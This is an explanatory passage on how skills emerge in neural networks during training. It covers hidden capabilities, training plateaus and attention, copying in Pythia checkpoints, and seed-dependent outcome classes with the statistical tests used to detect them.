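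Because the intervention happens during training, this is stronger evidence than switching off heads in a finished model, which can show what the model relies on now but not what it needed to learn the skill. Measuring structure is also no substitute for measuring skill, since Chen and colleagues found no correlation across random seeds between the amount of attention structure and the model's abilities.

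A skill can also exist in a network before ordinary tests detect it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary requests, some of the five runs succeeded nearly every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. But by about 6,000 steps, all five could produce small blue circles if the researchers either shifted the network's activations in the direction for "blue" or asked for a more intense blue than usual.

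The interventions do not seem to have supplied the missing ability, since neither worked before about 6,000 steps and both began to work at about the same time. The hidden ability also appeared suddenly, which Park and colleagues contrast with the gradual growth that others had found in grokking. A sudden rise in a score can therefore lag behind an equally sudden internal change.

The delay can be long. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, interventions began to work at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary requests for a woman in a hat still failed after two million. Someone relying on ordinary requests would conclude that the model had never learned to combine "woman" and "hat".

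### What keeps a network on a plateau

In Gopalani and Hu's task of summing neighbouring numbers, the network's attention shifted gradually towards the right inputs during the plateau. The network also began repeating itself within about 50 steps, and around 80% of its outputs matched the next one.

The activations behind those outputs had also become nearly identical. Gopalani and Hu measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between pairs of output positions, excluding the easy first one, rose to about 0.95. Both problems developed during training, since the untrained network had neither, and both eased as attention improved.

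Repetition may be the easiest thing for a transformer to learn. When Gopalani and Hu trained one to output the first number over and over, its loss fell without a noticeable plateau. In another task, they chose the data so that the correct output never contained the same number twice in a row. The network still got stuck producing only a few different numbers, though no longer in unbroken runs.

The researchers then changed the attention during training. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, and the similarity peaked very briefly at only about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. Because they changed only the attention, this is strong evidence that slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau.

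Another experiment tests whether the two-layer linear network is a good model of this plateau. In the linear network, fixing either weight at its final value removes the plateau. With $v = 1$ and $s = 1$, the equation for $u$ becomes $\tau\,du/dt = 1 - u$, so $u$ rises immediately. If the transformer worked the same way, starting it with either the attention or the later layers already trained should remove the plateau.

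Gopalani and Hu found that only the attention was responsible for the plateau. When they fixed the attention and the input embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token and its position) at their final values and retrained everything else, the network learned quickly, without a significant plateau. The plateau remained when they fixed only the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately after attention, or only the embeddings. In the linear network, two parts can produce a wait because they depend on each other, but in this transformer the two parts weren't equally responsible. They leave open why the right attention takes so long to learn.

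Real language models go through the same collapse very early in training. In Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity between activations rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. These results don't link the collapse to any later skill that arrives suddenly, such as copying.

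### Copying in the Pythia runs

Baherwani and colleagues asked what changes in a language model between the last checkpoint at which it can't copy and the first at which it can. They first had to determine when copying appeared in each Pythia run that learned it.

If a run gave the right digit at its last checkpoint, they searched backwards for the first checkpoint that did. Each test halved the remaining range, so about eight tests were enough to search all 154 checkpoints. This works only if a run never loses the skill after gaining it, which they report checking. They set the arrival time at the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. For instance, a run that first succeeded at step 60,000 would get an arrival time of 59,500.

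All ten runs learned the task at 160 million weights and at 410 million, so every failure was at a smaller size. Successful runs of the same size learned it at points scattered across training, so neither model size nor the amount of training determines when the skill arrives.

Within a run, the probability of the right digit stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, reports a jump from near zero to about 0.6 in one model with 410 million weights. Pythia's checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, and at that spacing the jump in this continuous measure took at most 0.7% of the run.

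To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues used patching, which means replacing part of a network's internal computation with values from elsewhere. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and just after the jump, then replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one. The head now attended to the same tokens as its later version, but the earlier checkpoint's parameters still determined what information it retrieved from those tokens and how the network used it.

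They repeated this for every head, ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the right digit, and kept the top 16. Patching all 16 together recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints. So the earlier checkpoint fell short mostly because its heads did not attend to the right places, and the rest of the network could already use the right information to answer.

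The heads' behaviour also fits the task. One had changed from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token, and another to finding the token to copy. These are the two parts of the mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described. According to the plain-language account, patching just these two heads recovered most of the improvement, while the paper emphasises that many heads contribute. Both can be true if several heads do overlapping work.

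Three other tasks gave similar results: finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something. In the last task, one attention head had been attending mostly to the wrong name, John, and switched to the right one, Mary. The sudden arrival of a skill can therefore involve correcting an existing attention pattern as well as forming a new one.

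Each arrival time in the main experiment was measured with a single prompt, which isn't enough to show that a model can copy in general. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on one model, the probability jumped at different times for different prompts. Their comparison of prompts included only models that solved every prompt, and only seven of the ten largest models did. The perfect score on the original task therefore depended partly on which prompt they used.

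They also compared the top 16 heads for different prompts. On average, two prompts shared 23% of the heads that appeared in either top 16, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. In one model the overlap was only 7%. This suggests that some of the mechanism is general, but that patching on one prompt also picks up heads that matter only for that prompt. Measuring recovery on the same prompt used to choose the heads also tends to overstate their general importance.

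The checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, so attention could have changed gradually between them. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested models with 160 million weights every ten steps, but training lasted only 5,000 steps and none of those models learned to copy. All the Pythia models they studied had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were simple, so it's unclear how well the explanation applies to harder skills.

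### A task with a known attention pattern

Baherwani and colleagues also built a task with a single correct attention pattern, which natural text lacks. In this linear-map task, the input is 16 random bits. Each of the 16 output bits depends on three particular input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are ones. The network has to attend to those three bits to compute the output bit.

As a transformer with one layer and eight heads trained, its overall loss fell in a series of drops, one for each output bit it learned. Around one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the attention of two heads changed from widely spread to concentrated on the right inputs. With different seeds, the network learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

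When the researchers pushed every head's attention towards the right inputs during training, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned almost immediately. With eight relevant bits per output instead of three, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with this help finished in under 1,000. This experiment tests how attention affects the course of training, which the patching experiment did not do because it changed only finished checkpoints.

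The results on this task also suggest that the right pattern is hard to find because there are so many candidates. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. The task was hardest when about half the bits mattered, where there are the most choices, and easy when only one or all of them did. If the difficulty came mainly from calculating with many bits, the task should have been hardest when all 16 mattered. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, which would explain why adding heads helped.

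Longer inputs also made the search harder. In a second artificial task, each output depended on three neighbouring cells, however long the row was. Lengthening the row turned smooth learning into a plateau followed by a drop, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Pushing attention towards the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. Both tasks required the network to find particular positions, whereas copying from text requires it to find particular content. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that attention based on content may behave differently.

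### Is there always gradual change beneath a sudden score?

Because gradient steps are small, some internal quantity always changes gradually if measured finely enough. This is not very informative, because how gradual a change looks depends on the choice of measure as much inside a network as it does for a test score. In the two-layer linear network with $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, the rise in $a$ takes up 22% of a run lasting $10\tau$, while the rise in the logarithm of $a$ takes up 57%.

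Hidden progress is more informative when it lets us predict the score. In the linear network, we could measure $a$ when it was $10^{-4}$ and calculate that half strength was $4.6\tau$ away. None of the studies above made a forecast like this for a real network. The work on grokking comes closest to providing a suitable measure, but Nanda and colleagues needed the trained network to define it.

A skill can arrive suddenly after a gradual build-up inside the network, but a jump in the score isn't enough to show that this happened. Internal structure in modular addition and attention in Gopalani and Hu's number task both changed gradually before the score jumped. In BERT and in Park and colleagues' image generators, the internal change also came first, but it was sudden. In the linear-map task, attention became concentrated in the same short period that the loss dropped.

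For copying in Pythia, the question is still open. The patching experiment shows that most of the network was ready by the checkpoint before the jump, but not how long it had been ready. Two further experiments would help answer that: patching the same attention patterns into checkpoints 5,000 and 10,000 steps earlier, and retraining the last 1,000 steps before the jump while saving the weights every few steps. If the attention grew steadily over those 1,000 steps, copying would still have arrived suddenly in the run as a whole, but an internal measure might give some warning.

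## When training runs fall into distinct outcome classes

Some of the smaller Pythia models had learned to copy digits by the end of training, while others of the same size, trained from different seeds, had not. This difference isn't enough to show that the outcomes are categorical, because a pass mark would also divide a continuous range of scores into two groups.

Outcomes are categorical on a final score if the distribution of that score over seeds has at least two separate peaks with few runs between them. An outcome class is the group of runs around one peak. Researchers have not agreed on how few is few enough, so a study is easier to judge if it reports the share of runs between the peaks as well as the share near each one.

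### A system with two end points

Small differences of degree between runs can grow into separate classes by the end of training. A one-line equation is enough to produce this:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3$$

Here $x$ might stand for how far a run leans towards one of two solutions to its task. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, it is larger than $x^3$, so it rises. If it is above 1, it falls. Every positive start therefore leads to +1 and, by symmetry, every negative start leads to −1. A run that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but the slightest disturbance sends it one way or the other. From a start at $x_0$, the solution is

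$$x(t) = \frac{x_0}{\sqrt{x_0^2 + (1 - x_0^2)\,e^{-2t}}}$$

Suppose the starting values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distribution has a single peak at 0. At first, 38% of runs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. That share falls to 16% at $t = 1$, 6% at $t = 2$ and 2% at $t = 3$.

Most of these runs never go through a plateau. Between 0 and 1, $x$ changes fastest at about 0.58. About 56% of runs start farther than this from zero, in either direction, so they slow down all the way to their end point. A run has a long plateau only if it starts very close to zero. From $x_0 = 0.001$, $x$ takes 4.6 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 3.0 to reach 0.9, but only about one run in 1,250 starts that close.

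If the starting points had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 1, most runs would go through a wait like this but would still end in the same two classes, so categorical outcomes don't require abrupt timing.

The equation also shows that the share of runs in each class can change while the end points stay at −1 and +1. If the mean of the starting values rises from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, with the standard deviation still 1, the share of runs that end at +1 rises from 31% to 50% to 69%.

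### Testing for more than one peak

A histogram is an unreliable guide to the number of peaks, because the width and position of its bars affect how many appear. Hartigan's dip test does without bars. It uses the cumulative distribution $F_n(x)$, which is the share of the $n$ runs that scored $x$ or less. If a distribution has a single peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and shallower after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve of that shape:

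$$D = \min_{G \in U} \, \max_x \, |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

where $U$ is the set of all single-peaked distributions. The researcher then draws many random samples of $n$ values from a flat distribution, which only just counts as single-peaked, and calculates the dip of each. The p-value is the share of those samples whose dip is at least as large as the observed one.

When the runs sit in two tight groups, the dip statistic $D$ is half the smaller group's share, so it is 0.25 for an even split and 0.025 if one run in twenty fails. Chance alone often produces a dip of 0.025 unless there are several hundred runs, so a large p-value is weak evidence that a rare class doesn't exist.

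A small p-value from the dip test is evidence only against a single peak. It doesn't show how many peaks there are, how many runs lie between them, or what produced them. Two kinds of run can also share one peak. The sum of two bell curves of equal size and spread has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If half the runs used a better method but gained only one standard deviation from it, the dip test would not detect the two groups.

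### How the choice of measure creates peaks

The number of peaks also depends on the scale of the score. Let $a$ be a run's accuracy, as a fraction, and let $z = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ be its log-odds. The log-odds are 0 at an accuracy of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, with the same values below zero at 10% and 1%. Suppose that, across seeds, the log-odds form one bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. On this measure there are no classes. The density of accuracy is then proportional to

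$$\frac{1}{a(1-a)} \, e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The exponential part is largest at 50% accuracy. The fraction in front is smallest there and grows towards 0% and 100%, because near those ends even runs with very different log-odds have similar accuracies. For $z$ near zero, the logarithm of the density differs from its value at $z = 0$ by about $z^2\left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\right)$. This is positive if the variance $\sigma^2$ is more than 2, and the density of accuracy then has a dip at 50% and a peak on either side.

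| Standard deviation of log-odds | Peaks in accuracy | Runs between 10% and 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 97% |
| 2 | Two | 73% |
| 5 | Two | 34% |
| 10 | Two | 17% |

When the log-odds of accuracy have a standard deviation of 2, accuracy has peaks near 2% and 98%, but nearly three quarters of the runs lie between 10% and 90%. With a standard deviation of 5, about a third do. A researcher who plotted only accuracy could mistake the second case for two classes with some runs in between, even though the log-odds of the same runs form a single hump.

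Accuracy and log-odds contain the same information about a run, so the share of runs between two fixed points is the same on both scales. If 34% of runs lie between 10% and 90% accuracy, then 34% lie between −2.2 and 2.2 in log-odds. A nearly empty stretch in the middle is therefore better evidence of classes than two peaks are, especially if the stretch is still wide compared with the spread of each group after a change of scale. (Runs that score exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so this check needs the model's probabilities and not only a count of right answers.)

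### Addition with 200 seeds per size

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest experiments on outcome classes and presented them at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. An earlier version of the work is *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). They trained transformers from scratch on addition, with 200 seeds at each model size. They varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers while keeping eight attention heads per layer, and separately varied the width from 1 to 12 heads per layer while keeping six layers.

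The sums were written in a format that earlier research had found to help with long numbers. Each digit has a label for its place, and the answer begins with the units. For 34 + 28, the model writes 2 and then 6, so it can work out each carry before it needs it. The training sums had up to 35 digits, with every length equally common, and the test sums had 40. Each run was tested on 64,000 sums, so the sampling error in each score was too small to account for the differences between runs.

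At the smallest sizes, no run could add 40-digit numbers, and the scores formed a single group near zero. At many larger sizes, the runs split into two groups, one with very low scores and one with very high scores. The share of runs in the high-scoring group tended to grow with size.

The most common score (the mode) jumped from low to high between two neighbouring sizes, while the mean rose much more smoothly. To examine the change in the mean, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the sums exactly right. The share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both improved gradually, including at the size where the mode jumped, except in the step from two layers to three.

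Success rates changed gradually in the sense that they took intermediate values over several sizes, but the results can't show the exact shape of the curve between them. There were only seven or eight sizes on each axis, and with 200 runs, an estimated success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

In a preliminary paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), greater depth changed a run's chance of success, whereas greater width improved the average score of the successful runs.

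### Whether the peaks come from exact-match scoring

Exact-match scoring could have created the two groups, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued it had created jumps with scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the runs with a continuous measure. For each test sum, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged these over all the sums:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_i L_i(x)$$

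Here $X$ is the set of test sums and $L_i(x)$ is the loss on the $i$-th token of sum $x$. They chose the maximum because mistakes are rare, and an average over the tokens would hide them. Suppose 39 tokens in an answer each have a loss of 0.01 bits and one has a loss of 8 bits. The average is only 0.21 bits, even though the answer is wrong.

At the sizes where accuracy fell into two groups, the distribution of this error generally had two peaks as well. The same was true with the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token in place of the largest loss. Neither measure has a cut-off at which the score jumps, so a hard threshold can't fully explain the groups.

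But the maximum can magnify small differences between runs without any threshold. Suppose a run makes a mistake that costs 8 bits on a share $\varepsilon$ of tokens, independently, and has no loss on the rest. For answers of 40 tokens, its expected maximum loss is

$$8\left(1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^{40}\right)$$

This is 0.3 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, and 7.0 bits when it is 5%. If $\varepsilon$ varies across seeds, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, the runs differ only by degree. The maximum loss still has two peaks, one near 0 and the other near 8 bits, and only a third of the runs fall between 10% and 90% of its range. The average loss per token for the same runs has one peak, near zero.

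This example is artificial, and the real error rates may not be spread so evenly. But it shows that a continuous measure can still push runs towards the ends of its range. Replacing the largest loss with the lowest probability doesn't answer the objection, since that measure also depends only on the worst token. A better check would be to plot each run's error rate per token on a logarithmic scale. If the successful and failing runs still formed separate groups, long answers couldn't explain the gap.

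### From gradual odds to a jump in the scaling curve

If the two groups are real, they offer an explanation for some breakthroughs with scale. The average score at a given size is

$$\bar{m} = q\,m_S + (1 - q)\,m_F$$

where $q$ is the probability of a successful run, $m_S$ is the average score of successful runs and $m_F$ is the average score of the others. Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture. Scaling up a model can change the scores within each group, the proportions of the mixture, or both.

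Suppose successful runs always score 90% and failing runs always score 2%, and only the proportions change over six model sizes.

| Model size | Probability of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The mean rises by 13 to 18 points at each step, though no run scores 37% or 55%. The most common score rises by 88 points between the third size and the fourth, although the probability of success rises only from 40% to 60%.

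A researcher who trains one run at each size draws one outcome from each row. The chance of a clean breakthrough, with failures up to some size and successes from then on, is 55%. Only 38% of those breakthroughs fall between the third and fourth sizes. Two laboratories could therefore each report a sharp jump, but at different sizes. In another 44% of cases, at least one model does worse than the next smaller one.

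Repeating the whole series with new seeds would test this explanation. If a breakthrough comes from a changing mixture of outcomes, the jump should move, and performance should drop at some point in some of the series. If every series jumps at the same size, the breakthrough has another cause.

Zhao and colleagues made this comparison with a second task, in which a model receives two numbers and counts from the first to the second. At each size, they trained models from 250 seeds to produce sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. They ranked the resulting curves for suddenness with the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used on BIG-Bench, and for linearity with a variant that is highest when all gains are equal.

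Seed 93 had the most sudden curve and seed 205 had the most linear, although both used the same data and training settings. The researchers picked these two for being extreme, so the comparison shows that both kinds of curve occur, but not how often. It also shows that a single series is a poor basis for saying whether a skill is emergent with scale. In their plain-language summary, Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on a single model to judge what models of a given size can do.

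### The smallest model that can succeed

A gradual rise in the chance of success doesn't explain how that chance first rises above zero. In the addition experiments, the successful group appeared suddenly, when depth reached three layers or width reached two heads. The distribution went from a single low group to one very low group and one very high one, without runs first improving a little.

Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance between the scores at each size and the scores at the largest size. With 200 runs at each, this amounts to sorting both sets of scores, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the differences:

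$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{200} \sum_{i=1}^{200} \left(a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest scores in the two sets. The distance fell most sharply at the sizes where the successful group first appeared, and only gradually where the mode jumped.

The square root in the formula doesn't account for the early fall. If every score were 0 or 1 and the largest models succeeded 90% of the time, the distance at a size with success rate $q$ would be $\sqrt{0.9 - q}$. Raising $q$ from 0 to 0.1 would lower the distance only from 0.95 to 0.89. A sharp fall at that stage therefore requires the scores of many runs to change at once.

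Zhao and colleagues suggest that the successful group appears at the minimum capacity a model needs for the task. A study with one run per size would usually overestimate this minimum, because most runs just above it fail. If 10% of runs at some size succeed, a researcher needs 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success.

How sudden the threshold appears depends on which model sizes were tested. No model has a depth between two and three layers, but going from one head to two roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer, and models of intermediate width might have had success rates between the two observed. It is also hard to tell whether models of a given size can't succeed or just rarely do. If the true success rate were 1.5%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 200 runs at that size would fail.

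The counting task gives stronger evidence of a real limit. Nearly all the one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but none could count to the longer test length. Extra width didn't make up for the missing depth, so the models didn't fail simply because they had too few weights.

The plain-language summary says that the switch isn't sudden. That is true of the chance of success once a model is large enough, but not of the first appearance of a group of successful runs. On this evidence, a jump in a curve with one run per model size may come from crossing a real threshold, or from a lucky run at one size after an unlucky run at the previous size.

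### Counting, where wider models can do worse

The counting task also shows why it helps to separate the chance of success from the quality of successful runs. When Zhao and colleagues increased the width of four-layer models, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. Among successful runs, now defined as those with more than 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout. The overall average fell at first because runs became less likely to succeed.

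For example, suppose that as models get wider, the average score of successful runs rises from 85% to 95%, but the share of runs that succeed drops from 80% to 60%. If failed runs score zero, the average across all runs falls from 68% to 57%. The wider models that learn to count do it better, but someone looking only at the overall average would conclude that wider models count worse.

Removing low scorers from a group can raise its average even if no remaining run improves. If some runs that scored 55% at one width had scored 45% at the next, they would have dropped out of the successful group and raised its average. This is a bigger concern for counting than for addition because the failing runs are more spread out. The clearest two-group result on the continuous measure came from a two-layer model with a 25% failure rate, and its failing group formed a wide, low peak on the tail of the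 successful one. The counting results are therefore better evidence that success rates can fall with size than that runs divide sharply into two classes.

Larger language models also do worse on some tasks, though on many of these, performance improves again at even larger sizes. Changes in the share of training runs that succeed could explain some of these cases, but testing that would require many runs at each size. The counting result shows only that the explanation works for small transformers.

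### Relearning multiple-choice questions

Addition and counting each have a fixed procedure that always gives the right answer, which might make clear successes and failures more likely. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

Training a capable language model from scratch many times would have been very expensive, so the researchers took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with new random values. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of English news text and MMLU-style questions. The runs differed in their random values and data order. In the earlier version of the paper, they trained 20 runs of each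 model on each mixture.

The results depended on how much of the mixture consisted of questions:

| Share of MMLU-style questions | Results for the 0.5-billion-weight model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs scored close to 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at or above about 25% |
| Over 20% | Runs consistently scored above 25% |

With 10% questions, the larger model consistently scored above 25%. More practice and a larger model both moved runs from the low group to the high one, much as greater size did for addition. Results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, followed the same general pattern.

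The groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU, where a dip test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Some low-scoring groups that looked the same by accuracy differed in loss. Runs that form two groups on one measure can therefore form more than two on another, and the dip test doesn't show how many groups there are. The objection about the worst token in a long answer hardly applies here, because an MMLU answer is just the letter of an option.

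Across runs, the distribution of average pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, had only one peak. If some runs had simply failed to train properly, they should have been worse at predicting text too. The division was specific to multiple-choice questions.

Zhao and colleagues propose that the groups arise because skills compete for a small model's limited capacity, and the random start and data order influence which ones the model learns. The mixture experiment fits that account, but it doesn't isolate competition, because increasing the share of questions also gives the model more practice on them. Keeping the number of questions fixed and changing only the amount of news text would separate the two explanations.

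### What the low-scoring models lacked

A model that knew nothing but always picked an option would get about 25% on a four-option test. The runs in the low group scored near zero because they didn't give a valid option at all. The runs in the high group did, but only those that scored clearly above 25% also used what they knew to choose the answer.

The two classes therefore differ in whether a model follows the answer format, not in whether it understands the subjects. The runs began with the same lower layers, taken from a model that scored 39.5% before the researchers replaced its upper weights. A model in the low group might still have much of the relevant knowledge but be unable to express it as a letter.

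The result is still a kind of categorical outcome. Suppose a run gives a valid option on a share $v$ of the questions and gets 30% of those right. Its score is then $0.3v$. If runs varied gradually in how often they followed the format, their scores would be spread across the range from 0% to 30%. A gap in that range means that most runs follow the format either almost always or almost never.

It is less certain whether the larger model also divides this way. In the earlier version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues trained it on mixtures containing 0.01% to 0.5% questions and found a more continuous transition. Many of its runs followed the format on only some questions, so they fell between the two groups. They suggested that a few examples might be enough to draw out an ability the larger model already had. The later version reports two groups in the larger model's accuracy and several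 in its loss. Neither description is well supported, because each mixture had only 20 runs, which gives an observed split of 50% a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

### Partly retrained models and independent runs

The MMLU runs also weren't independent, because each kept the lower layers of the same pretrained network and replaced only the upper weights. The runs couldn't differ in what pretraining had put in those lower layers, which could make them more alike than independent runs would be. The procedure could also create a division that ordinary training wouldn't, because a trained network given random upper weights has to relearn how to use its own activations in a short time. The experiment shows how runs divide when they relearn a skill under these conditions, but not how often independently pretrained models would divide in the same way.

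The addition and counting runs don't have this problem, since each began from its own random weights. But they used small models, each trained on a single task, and a third experiment, on turning English statements into questions, also used a narrow dataset. Independent runs of models trained on ordinary text would be more relevant to language models in general.

The ten Pythia runs at each size come closest. Baherwani and colleagues say their copying results confirm that the emergence of a skill is random across seeds. Because those runs differ from the start of pretraining, the failures among the smaller models are better evidence that seeds matter in ordinary language models. But pass-or-fail results can't show whether the runs' final abilities fall into two separate groups or vary continuously.

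Researchers could use the existing checkpoints to test better for categorical outcomes by averaging the probability of the right digit over many prompts and comparing the final values across seeds. But a dip test on ten runs could detect only a fairly even split between outcomes. To study a skill that one run in ten fails to learn, they would need to train hundreds of small models from scratch, as Zhao and colleagues did for addition.

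## Whether outcome classes are different rules or ends of a continuum

Two peaks in a distribution of scores don't show what the runs around each peak have in common. The runs may follow the same rule, so they respond the same way to every input of a given kind. They may share an internal mechanism that produces the response. Or they may only have similar totals, like two students who both score 60% but get different questions wrong. These possibilities are easiest to tell apart on a task where researchers can write down the competing rules in advance.

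### Two rules for forming a question

An English speaker turns "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front: "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Someone who had seen only sentences like this could adopt either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is correct, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move "does" here, but they give different results when the subject includes a clause with its own auxiliary.

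| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Input | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. |
| Output of the linear rule | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Output of the hierarchical rule | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. On this out-of-distribution test, a model that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%. Both score 100% on ordinary test questions.

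A score of 0% is as informative as 100% because a model with no rule would sometimes be right by luck. Qin and colleagues put random guessing at about 25%, so a model that gets every sentence wrong must be making a systematic mistake. That mistake could be something other than the linear rule, such as garbled output. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, checked this in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. They scored only the first word of each question because the networks often made unrelated errors later. Most kinds of network began the question with one of the sentence's two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time, so a low score meant they had moved the first auxiliary.

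A score between the two ends means the model applies neither rule consistently. In one of the recurrent designs, scores ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds, with a median of 64%. So even when a task has two clear rules, some networks may not adopt either one.

### Stable and unstable runs

Qin and colleagues trained six-layer transformers from 50 seeds on each of several datasets. Besides questions, most of the datasets included statements that the model only had to copy. The researchers could use these to show the model centre-embedded sentences (where a clause interrupts the main one, as in the unicorn example) without showing it how to turn them into questions. When the training data had no centre-embedded sentences, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule.

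Some mixtures of centre-embedded and simpler sentences gave much less consistent results. In some runs, accuracy on the out-of-distribution test kept swinging up and down, even though the training loss and ordinary test accuracy were steady. To measure the swings, Qin and colleagues used total variation, the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} |A_t - A_{t-1}|$$

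Here $A_t$ is the accuracy at checkpoint $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of checkpoints, which is about 150 (one every 2,000 steps over 300,000 steps). A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.007, while one that moves 20 points between every two checkpoints has 0.2. A run that stays at 60% throughout has a total variation of zero, so a run can be stable by this measure without following either rule.

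In all five mixtures they tested this way, every stable run ended at 0% or 100%. The less stable a run was, the less consistently it applied a rule. They found a similar pattern in a second task, in which the model has to change a verb from past to present tense, for example by replacing "smiled" in "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" with either "smiles" or "smile".

However, Qin and colleagues remark that accuracy is clearly bimodal only when they exclude the unstable runs. Those runs aren't a random sample, because accuracy is bounded between 0% and 100% and runs near either end have less room to fluctuate.

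Suppose runs differ by degree in their tendency towards the hierarchical rule, and in every run this tendency fluctuates by 0.4 in log-odds between checkpoints. That fluctuation changes the score by 10 points at 50% accuracy but by only half a point at 1%. If the tendencies form a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 in log-odds, about a third of runs score between 10% and 90%. Excluding every run whose score swings by more than about 3.6 points would remove almost exactly that third. The remaining runs would form two separate groups, even though the underlying tendencies had no gap.

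Because of this exclusion, the evidence shows only that runs whose accuracy settles do so at one of two values, not that all runs end in one of two classes. This is still a substantive finding, since a run could have settled at 60%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the unstable runs alternate between competing rules, which could be tested on the existing checkpoints. If an unstable run is usually near 0% or near 100% and passes quickly between them, it is alternating between the two rules. If it spends most of its time at intermediate scores, it is better described as a point on a continuum.

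### How varied data affects the outcome

Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements and found that stable runs don't always follow a general rule. They counted a run as committed to a rule if it scored above 95% or below 5%. With centre-embedded statements, they identified three regimes.

| Distinct structures | Behaviour during training | Result |
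|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | Memorised structures, no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Outcomes vary between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable | Hierarchical rule |

The same three regimes appeared with data that favoured the linear rule. That experiment kept 99% of the copied statements simple and varied the structures in the remaining 1%. With enough variety in that 1%, the runs settled on the linear rule.

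The memorising runs show why a total score can be misleading. When the copied statements all had the same structure, models applied the hierarchical rule to that structure and similar ones, but scored about 25% on very different ones. If 40% of the test sentences have familiar structures, a model that gets all of those right and 25% of the rest scores 55% overall ($0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 25$). A model that gets a random 55% of every kind of sentence right has the same total, even though it doesn't apply the rule consistently to any structure.

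### Question formation in larger and smaller models

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 seeds per condition and 600,000 training steps, twice as many as before. They varied the model's depth while keeping 90% of the copied sentences centre-embedded. The three-layer models formed one group around 70%, and a few reached 100%. The six-layer models split, with most at 100% and some at 0%. The loss also split, and the dip test rejected a single peak.

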